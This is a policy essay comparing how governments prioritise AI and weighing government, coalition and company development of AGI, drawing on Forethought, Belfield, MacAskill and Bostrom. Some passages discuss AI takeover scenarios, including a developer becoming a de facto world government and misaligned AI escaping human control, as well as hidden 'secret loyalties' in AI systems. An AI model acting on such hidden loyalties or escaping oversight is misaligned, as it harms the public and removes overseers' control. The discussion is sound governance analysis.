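The EU has turned concern about advanced AI into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to Stanford HAI, providers must disclose information about their models and assess and reduce any systemic risk the models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover. No other government in this comparison has a penalty of that size aimed specifically at frontier developers. It is too early to judge much from the Commission's use of this power.

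Passing the law does not show that Europe puts safety ahead of industry. In July 2025, a coalition of 38 creative-industry organisations complained that the Commission was implementing the act in a way that favoured model developers. The Commission also wants Europe to use and build more AI, and in October 2025 it published strategies for adopting AI in science and the main industrial sectors.

The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from three in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because of EuroHPC, a joint programme that funds European machines. The EU's AI factories give researchers and start-ups access to such computers, and its planned gigafactories would be much larger sites for training the most advanced models. Bego attributes the wider push to a fear of depending on foreign suppliers in a more hostile world. Europe is treating AI as an asset here, although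 having its own models would also give it more power to insist on its own safety rules.

Public contracts are modest by comparison. In the European countries that Stanford HAI tracked, including Britain, they came to about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. Germany accounted for $505 million, two-fifths of it in 2024, and France for $320 million. The figures understate spending because they leave out research grants, but they also overstate it because they usually count long-term agreements at the most a public body might spend.

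Announced sums are far larger than public contracts. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition credits France with committing $117 billion to AI infrastructure, about 366 times the value of its public AI contracts over 12 years. Private and foreign investors promised most of that money, and President Macron presented their pledges at a summit in Paris. The announcement is good evidence that Macron wanted data centres in France and spent his own time on them, but very poor evidence of what the French state would pay.

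### Britain, India and the Gulf

Britain stands out for the technical specialists at its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. They test frontier models, in some cases before release, so the government has staff who can check developers' claims independently. They depend on the developers' cooperation, however, because no British law makes companies submit their models. By the autumn of 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI, although it had moved against narrower abuses such as AI tools for making sexual images of children. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed.

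British public bodies awarded AI contracts worth $454 million in 2024, more than a quarter of the country's total since 2013 and over twice Germany's figure for that year. The government also pays for supercomputers that researchers can use, and Kalash notes that it treats data centres as critical national infrastructure. It seems to take AI seriously and to prefer not to legislate on it. It may have put attracting AI companies ahead of passing a bill, or the parliamentary timetable may have been too crowded with other business.

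India has pledged $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, which supports domestic developers. That is a large sum for a new technology programme, but less than a dollar per Indian. India also started from a low base. All of South Asia had two state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, and the region had produced 21 of the models in Epoch AI's broad count, most of them Indian, compared with 849 from China. India has begun to gain more leading AI researchers than it loses, though Stanford HAI does not establish how much the mission contributed.

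Gulf governments pursue AI mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, often from oil. Saudi Arabia's Project Transcendence includes a $100 billion investment in AI, 80 times India's pledge. Rulers who control such funds can commit money without the long negotiations a parliament would demand. But the funds also expect a return, so their purchases may show only that their managers consider AI a good investment. Despite such pledges, the whole of the Middle East and North Africa had only three state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, though that count excludes planned systems and those in wholly private hands. Saudi Arabia has passed few AI laws, if any. The United Arab Emirates has built its own models, the Falcon series, and is a partner in OpenAI's international data centre programme, so it is pursuing both independence and foreign partnership.

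### Counts of strategies, laws and speeches

Several organisations count what governments publish about AI, and the totals are rising. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose by 21 per cent that year to 1,889, more than nine times the number in 2016. The table shows how many AI-related laws some G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

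| Country | AI-related laws, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 25 |
| South Korea | 17 |
| France | 10 |
| Japan | 10 |
| Italy | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 6 |
| Germany | 5 |
| China | 1 |
| India | 1 |

The 25-to-1 gap between the United States and China in these numbers is not a reliable measure of how much priority each government gives AI. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), researchers search legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", check the results with AI and by hand, and count each law once. An American act against fake intimate images therefore counts as much as South Korea's framework law for the whole field. The count excludes rules issued by Chinese regulators because they are not statutes, and the EU's AI Act has no entry of its own because the list covers individual countries.

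Counts of AI mentions in legislatures have a different flaw, which is that they lack a comparison with other subjects. The 1,889 mentions in 75 countries average about 25 per country, or one a fortnight, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how often the same legislators mentioned housing or farming. Word counts within a single document are no better. The draft of China's plan mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*, but set no headline target for it.

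National strategies are the weakest evidence of the three. The data record what governments publish rather than what they carry out, and Stanford HAI advises treating them as a sign of intent. Foreign advisers and international bodies help countries write strategies, so a new one may partly reflect the help available. In May 2025 the African Union called AI a strategic priority for the continent, where many countries had no formal strategy. The counts show that AI is on the agenda of most governments, rich and poor, but they don't measure its priority against other subjects.

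### Attention between governments

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical apart from the name, which is the Super Intelligence Dialogue in Washington's version and the AI Dialogue in Beijing's. Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

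The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that exchanges about AI were part of economic and trade consultations shortly before the summit. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has explained the dialogue more fully than any other American official. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the same speech covered tariff cuts. AI was important enough for two presidents to discuss, but it was on the same agenda as goods trade.

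The warning channel could become a credible sign of concern about risk, because a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its main rival. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government must be able to make its own companies report serious incidents before it can pass on a warning. The US president's task force is still considering whether to recommend such a requirement. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

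Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These questions were still open on 17 November, the day before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to hold back.

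The United Nations has also been active on AI, though it has less power to impose binding rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly approved an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on the technology's risks, the Associated Press reported. The briefing did not commit the Council's members to anything, but the choice of speakers reflects who builds frontier AI and how much governments rely on its developers to explain it.

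### The six signs compared

The table below compares these governments with the United States. "Missing" means there is too little evidence to judge that sign. Only the columns for money and binding rules have no missing entries. The money entries mix contracts, pledges and investment funds, so they cannot be used to rank the governments.

| Government | Rank in strategy | Leaders' time | Money | Staff | Binding rules | Something given up |
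|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Near the top | High | Fast growth from a small base | Senior, mostly with other jobs | Few on developers; firmer on investment in rivals | A major supplier; some popularity |
| China | First among frontier sciences; no headline target | Some, at summits and on global governance | $47.5 billion chip fund; AI total missing | Missing | Regulators' rules; one statute | Possibly access to better chips; extent missing |
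| European Union | Missing | Missing | Many new supercomputers; total missing | Missing | Strongest on paper; barely tested | Missing |
| United Kingdom | Missing | Missing | $454 million in contracts in 2024 | Specialist testing institute | None specific to frontier AI | Missing |
| India | Missing | Missing | $1.25 billion pledged | Missing | One AI-related law | Missing |
| Gulf states | Missing | Missing | $100 billion pledged by Saudi Arabia | Missing | Few or none in Saudi Arabia; others missing | Missing |

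## The case for development by governments

Writers who want governments to build the most powerful AI systems propose three main arrangements. One state could run a project alone, a coalition of democracies could run one together, or a government could pay for a public model that people use alongside private ones. An argument for one arrangement can be a poor argument for another because, for example, a coalition has to trust its members with its secrets, and a public model leaves private developers free to carry on.

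### Who should hold the power that AGI might bring

The argument from legitimacy is that building AGI first might bring political power as well as profit, and that a company is the wrong kind of body to hold it. The fullest version is in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI, reasons roughly as follows:

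1. Developers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people choose for them. If they fail, nobody controls the result and it hardly matters who was in charge.
2. Someone has to choose those aims. By default the developer's governing board has the final say, including in cases that the written rules do not settle.
3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
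4. The developer gains such a lead that, unless others act quickly, they can no longer stop it. It might automate almost the entire economy, build an army very rapidly or disarm other powers without bloodshed.
5. Whoever controls the developer is then in effect a world government. They may choose to give power back, but nobody can make them.
6. Nobody designed company boards to hold political power or has tested them at it, whereas democracy is the best way of handling such power that anyone has tried. It would therefore be better for a government to lead the project.

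If a company built AGI, control would lie either with its chief executive or with its formal governance. Control by the chief executive would amount to one-person rule. Under formal governance, the chief executive could still outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them once AGI was running. Even if the formal rules held, the largest shareholders, whom the public does not choose, could overrule everyone else.

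The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The intelligence explosion would have to be fast enough that rivals had no time to respond, and it would have to continue well past AGI. It would also have to be concentrated, meaning that the project could keep improving its systems without relying on outsiders. Forethought thinks that nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, but that the evidence does not rule them out. It concludes that the scenario makes government development more desirable than it would otherwise be, though other considerations could outweigh this.

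Even if all three conditions hold, putting a democratic government in charge may make it more likely that somebody gains unchecked power, though it may also make the holder of that power more trustworthy. Forethought considers a company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because the state it operates in has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A government's own project has no such authority above it, so only other countries could restrain it, for instance by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5 per cent chance of gaining unchecked power and a government project has a 20 per cent chance. The government project is then safer only if it is less than a quarter as likely as the company to abuse that power once it has it.

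Forethought proposes involving several governments, so that if one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. This makes legitimacy a much better argument for a coalition than for a single state, where a president could do most of what people fear from a chief executive.

A coalition of democracies would still leave out most of humanity. Forethought defends this partly on the grounds that the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy in which it lost so much power. It also calculates that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is an increase of only about one. This comparison depends heavily on counting in powers of ten. In absolute numbers, the second step adds about 7 billion people, far more than the first. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries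 in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

### Guarding the models

A government can protect a project from spies in ways that companies find difficult. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, uses a five-level security scale from RAND. A developer at level three could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while level five is meant to stop the most capable states. As of September 2024, no AI company had reached level three. Companies may have improved since, but the top levels would require a different way of working. Staff might have to disclose their finances and drug use, get approval before travelling to a conference, and work in cramped, windowless rooms.

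These measures do not require the state to own or run the laboratory. Private defence contractors already work under government vetting and secrecy rules, and intelligence agencies could help AI companies in the same way. The security argument therefore supports government protection of developers more directly than government development. It also favours a single state over a coalition, because each additional member gives spies another target.

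Theft is a much greater danger when a single project is far ahead than when many developers have similar models and a thief gains little by stealing one. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

### Freedom from profit and investors

Companies also face commercial pressure to move quickly. Belfield lists competition, shareholders and limited cash as reasons for a company to release a model early, and adds that the company does not bear the full cost of harm to outsiders. In June, Fortune (2026) described AI companies as burning tens of billions of dollars a year, though Anthropic was a partial exception because it was on course for its first profitable quarter. A government can fund research through taxes or borrowing, and it can leave a finished model unreleased without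 going bankrupt.

But governments have their own reasons to hurry. In September, Altman and Amodei backed proposals to pace development so that safety work could keep up. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China and arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Executives lose little by favouring a slowdown that their rivals have not yet accepted, so their support does not prove that the companies would have been patient. Still, Trump's response makes it hard to believe that a government project under him would have been more patient.

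Public ownership can reintroduce the profit motive. *Automatic for the people?*, a Reuters column by Dolan, reports that the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, and that Trump remarked that he "should have asked for more". A treasury that relied on dividends from AI would have its own interest in early releases.

A government's freedom from investors is an advantage only if the government is not racing too. A coalition with a large lead over its rivals has the best chance of avoiding a race, because it could stop for several months and still be ahead. A single state with a close competitor may rush for military reasons instead of commercial ones.

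### Two designs for a coalition

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks this partnership, a private project and a national project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
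| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | The developer releases nothing until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The developer does not use AI to violate rights or undermine democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
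| Feasible | The project has a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others. This sum is crude because ranks do not show how far apart the options are, and the criteria may not matter equally. Still, a national project does worse than a private one on four of the seven criteria. Belfield supports heavy state involvement, but his ranking gives no overall reason to prefer a single state to private companies.

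National projects rank last on peace because other states may fear that the winner will use its AI against them, and may respond with sabotage, sanctions or threats of attack. A coalition would worry them less, since one leader would struggle to secretly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. Its members would also have to tell one another when large training runs were taking place, and they could share some of that information with a rival to reassure it.

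The coalition's first-place ranking on misuse is less secure, because its members may not restrain the United States much. Belfield expects Washington to consult its allies and then decide, so they could not outvote it. Their main protection would be the threat to leave and take their chip factories, engineers and energy with them. He doubts that they could carry out this threat, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

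William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes firmer powers for the allies in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The other countries would have a real say over only a few important decisions, which should make the plan easier for the US government to accept and less prone to bureaucratic delay.

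The United States would own 52 per cent of the project. Eight other founding members would share 15 per cent: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

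The rule requiring the founding members' consent may be the only one that restrains the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5 per cent. That is just over two-thirds, so it could win a major vote alone. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, includes a draft treaty that requires the two-thirds vote but not the founding members' consent. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and this omission may be an oversight, but negotiators would need to correct it.

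The plan also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down its data centres. If engineers can make this work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members, and six members would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill suspects that Washington might refuse to give foreign leaders an off switch. As a weaker alternative, each country could own part of the hardware and destroy only its own share.

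Company engineers would still build most of the system, because the project would hire a firm such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Members would ban other frontier training aimed at automating AI research and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for the ability to pause at dangerous moments. That is a poor trade if the monopoly fails, since the coalition would have sped up AI without gaining the ability to pause. This could happen if, for example, China kept training its own models.

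The coalition also has to reassure the countries outside it. The prospect of a world government might drive them to steal the model, bomb data centres or neglect safety to catch up. MacAskill would therefore offer countries that stay out of the race a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. It is unclear how anyone could enforce that promise against a superintelligent project.

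The US might join an international project to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. MacAskill thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't. The plan may therefore lack support until very late. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, Forethought studies international projects mainly to find something safer than a US-only project, and does not necessarily consider them ideal.

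### Will states step in anyway?

Forethought also argues that if a company came close to AGI, its government would probably take control, hastily and without allies. The practical choice would then be between a planned government project and an improvised one, so the argument does not depend on governments being wise.

Events in 2026 give this case some support. On Tuesday 24 February, Defence Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms within three days, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, and when TIME asked Trump whether he would take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". Kalash thinks nationalisation by such means has already begun, a view also expressed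 in The Cairo Review.

This shows that the US government will intervene at short notice, but not that it wants to train models itself. Hegseth wanted fuller use of a product Anthropic had already built, and a minority stake would leave the company's managers in charge. If a government keeps getting what it wants through contracts and threats, it may never need to develop models itself.

Even if a takeover is likely, that does not mean governments should begin one now. They could prepare a plan and hope not to use it. MacAskill is more confident that researchers should work out the details of a good project than that governments should set one up.

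### The revival of 2026

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path, Futurism reported. He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", according to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*. In November 2025, he had suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

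Altman does not claim that private development is better in principle, even though he heads a leading developer. But he loses nothing by praising an arrangement he does not expect to happen, and a partnership could help OpenAI pay its enormous bills. The journalist Casey Newton understood him to oppose nationalisation, at least for now.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over the AI companies without any partnership or payment. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that wealthy owners cannot be trusted to hold. He pointed out that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors. Some readers took the column for a call to bail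 out the industry, so he published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He wrote there that the owners should receive nothing and that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

The point about outsiders is a good one, though it could equally justify compulsory inspections. The proposed method is much weaker. It is uncertain how much power the act gives the government over companies, even short of a takeover, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. That would be expensive, since OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn. Using the act would also give the decisions to the president and the Pentagon, although Ackerman objects to AI becoming embedded in the "Security State".

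In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something less drastic, a public fund that would own half of each big AI company. According to American Action Forum, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the proceeds could fund direct payments to the public. With half the votes, the state would have a strong veto but would need another shareholder's support to pass a proposal, and the companies would still develop the AI. Trump told reporters that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics, but he has spoken mainly of sharing the profits.

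R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. This pattern is a reason for caution, but it does not answer the legitimacy argument, which rests on the claim that AGI could give its developer a kind of power that earlier technologies did not.

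Distrust of the companies also leads many politicians to support regulation. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia "cannot be trusted" and that new laws were therefore needed, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, warns in the same report that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If outside inspection stopped working, the case for public control would be stronger, but a government laboratory would have just as much trouble understanding its own models.

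### If progress is slow or many developers share it

If instead rivals match each new model within months and AI changes the economy over decades, the legitimacy argument is much weaker, because courts, competitors and foreign governments can still constrain every developer. A sudden takeover by the state also becomes less likely. MacAskill has moved some way toward this view. In Forethought's newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone may be relatively muted. He also now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems follow human intentions.

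The case for Belfield's partnership depends more on rising costs than on a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. In 2024, he expected a frontier training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it to cost about ten times as much. Governments would then have good reason to pool their money. He acknowledges that the case becomes much weaker if larger models stop improving, if better methods make training cheaper or if developers can spread the work across many sites. If progress is slow, the argument about profit holds up best, because a company in a hurry can release a harmful product at any time.

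A public model makes most sense in this slower world. In the 2023 essay *Build AI by the People, for the People*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls for the US government to fund and direct its own models alongside private ones. Elected officials would oversee the programme and could direct it to protect privacy or avoid unlicensed data. Small businesses and charities could build on the results. The government would not need to make chips or run every data centre, but Schneier thinks that if it only bought private models, the public would have too little knowledge of, and control over, how companies train them.

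*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes starting one step earlier, with publicly owned cloud computing. A few firms control most of the computing power that AI needs, and a public supplier could give researchers an alternative. This use of the act is more modest than Ackerman's proposal to use it against the companies themselves.

Cost is a growing problem for a public model. Schneier put a competitive training run at more than $100 million, which a federal agency could afford, but a run in Belfield's range would cost at least 100 times as much. But a public model does not have to be the most powerful one to be useful. Schneier concedes that public AI might improve more slowly and be lower in quality, and thinks wider access would make up for this. That trade-off is reasonable if AI turns out to be like electricity or medical research. But in an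 intelligence explosion, a public model that lagged behind would do nothing to stop a private developer from taking power.

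## The case for development by companies under outside checks

When a private company builds AI and a government supervises it, either of them can stop a dangerous project. The company can decline to train or release a model, and the government can forbid it to do either. A government that builds the model itself makes both decisions. This is the main structural argument for leaving development with companies, and it does not depend on executives being better people than officials.

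In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The White House imposed the restriction through export controls, over Anthropic's protests, according to Swanson in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, a newsletter that opposes most AI regulation. If the same institution had both built and supervised the models, the public might never have heard of either dispute.

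A second veto could make a dangerous project much less likely to go ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a company and a government would each wrongly approve such a project 20 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A government working alone would let it go ahead 20 per cent of the time, but if both had to agree, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. If any of three companies could try, with the government's approval still required, the chance would be about 10 per cent. These figures overstate the benefit, because a company and its government often want the same things, such as beating China, and so tend to make the same mistakes. A second veto will also stop some good projects.

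### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, compares having one Western developer with having several. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They consider how a single project would affect racing among Western developers, racing with China, the concentration of power and the protection of model weights from theft.

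A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would be under less pressure to neglect safety. The improvement might be modest, because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer. Rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also prefer a safer product if they can identify it, but this is hard because a system that behaves well in ordinary use may still be dangerous in situations that customers never see.

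The effect of a single Western project on the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Because a large lead leaves time to pause, speeding up American development could make the race less intense. A project with all the West's computing power might be faster, but bureaucracy and lost innovation might instead slow it down. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had set up the project to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause even with a comfortable lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear.

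They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, though not about how much. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no Western competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. Outside expertise is particularly important for detecting secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve particular people. A single project could also keep its best system for itself, whereas competing companies sell theirs quickly because a rival will if they don't. It would probably be closer to the government too, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five.

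Careful design of a government project could reduce some of this. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a later leader could reverse a policy of selling access, whereas companies in a competitive market need to sell access to survive.

It is also unclear how a single project would affect the theft of models, according to Hadshar and Davidson. It would give thieves fewer security systems to attack and would have the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. If it employed more people than the separate companies combined, spies would have more potential recruits. The government could instead secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. On balance, a single project would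 probably do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

This analysis may underrate how much having several targets helps a thief. If rival companies have similar models, a thief needs to rob only one of them. A thief with a 30 per cent chance of success against a single project would have about a 49 per cent chance of at least one success against three companies, even if the chance against each was only 20 per cent. The models are therefore only as safe as the worst-protected company, and competition alone is unlikely to fix that.

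### Why centralising might do harm

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think that centralising American AI development would be harmful, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and bring only small benefits, though they are most confident that nobody should be confident either way. They think the benefits would be small because they expect China to speed up in response, believe regulators could control most of the harm from racing among American companies, and assume Washington would be able and willing to protect several developers. They also think centralising would let fewer people help shape the future and would raise the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. They have not seen a design that removes this risk, since a project that became powerful enough could ignore its own checks and balances.

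The judgement depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent would care more about whether a developer can stop without losing to a rival, and less about who runs the project, because humans might not control its systems for long. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the balance of risks could weigh against their view, that regulation could fail, and that China could lack the chips to speed up.

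Their judgement would be of little practical use if a single project were inevitable, but they deny that it is. One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make money. That doesn't follow, because two sellers usually compete on price, which leaves less revenue to split. Their better point is that antitrust law already discourages monopolies.

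Some also argue that the first developer to automate its own research will leave everyone else behind. They think governments could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments could also require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Such rules would spread power, but would also give more people access to dangerous models.

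Finally, Hadshar and Davidson think the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the gap between the two arrangements. If that is right, anyone making a case for private development needs to specify how it would be set up.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, and the host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He considers this close to current practice. Alphabet and Meta, for example, are publicly traded, although ordinary investors could not easily buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when he wrote. His most detailed example is a single American firm, AGI Corp, with three classes of share.

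| Class | Votes per share | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | As for class B, with founder shares for key parties |

All three classes pay out profits, so a foreign investor could share in the income without gaining much control over the technology. A limit of perhaps 20 per cent would apply to any single foreign country. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much a shareholder's share of the income can differ from their share of control. If investors held 1,000,000 class A shares and founders held 1,000 class C shares, the founders would have half the votes with about 0.1 per cent of the shares. A cap on ownership would do little to limit control unless it also covered votes.

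Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with a share in the profits would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it, and that influential Americans with shares would resist any attempt to seize it. He concedes that shareholdings would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

Bostrom also thinks his model is fairer than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and it depends on AGI Corp's shares being spread as widely as shares in general, although its founders and early investors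 would start with large holdings. A democracy building AGI alone answers only to its own citizens, which gives Bostrom a fair reply to the legitimacy argument for government development. But people without savings would gain little from the right to buy shares.

The host government would keep the power to ban a product, vet technical staff or halt development until the company met safety standards. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make these promises harder to break, the company could put data centres and even model weights in other countries. Several foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys that let them jointly shut down the company's American data centres. These protections could make supervision harder, because they may also prevent the host government from easily stopping the company.

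Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties to enforce this bargain. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts to enforce the constitutional protection of private property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to continue its nuclear cooperation with Britain after the war, but it ended the cooperation unilaterally in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. MacAskill's coalition would have to overcome this problem. But property rights can fail too. Many Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the same war, and emergency laws have allowed officials to freeze or seize foreign assets.

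### How strong are the two vetoes?

Bostrom says his model has "something of a dual veto structure", because a project needs the approval of both the company and the host government. He counts only one veto in a government project like the Manhattan Project. This is a little unfair to governments, since Congress, a court or a board of experts like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might also be able to block such a project. But a company adds a veto held by people the president cannot dismiss.

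A company's veto is decisive if no other company can build AGI, but if several can, another may build the harmful product and take the profit, as Bostrom acknowledges. Hadshar and Davidson's argument against concentrated power, however, requires several developers. The two main arguments for private development therefore favour different numbers of companies, though Bostrom himself takes no position on whether there should be one or many.

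The government's veto is weakest when AI is advancing fastest, because regulations take time to draft. Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulators could keep up with systems that passed human ability and went on improving. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulatory codes. His remedies are regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials stationed inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. These would help the government act in time, but the more closely it worked with the company, the less independent their decisions would be of each other.

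State shareholdings have the same drawback. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) points out that OpenAI's offer of a 5 per cent stake to the US government made this theoretical question a practical one. If the government held the 50 per cent stake that Senator Sanders wants, it would have a large share of each company's veto as well as its own veto.

### Objections to open global investment

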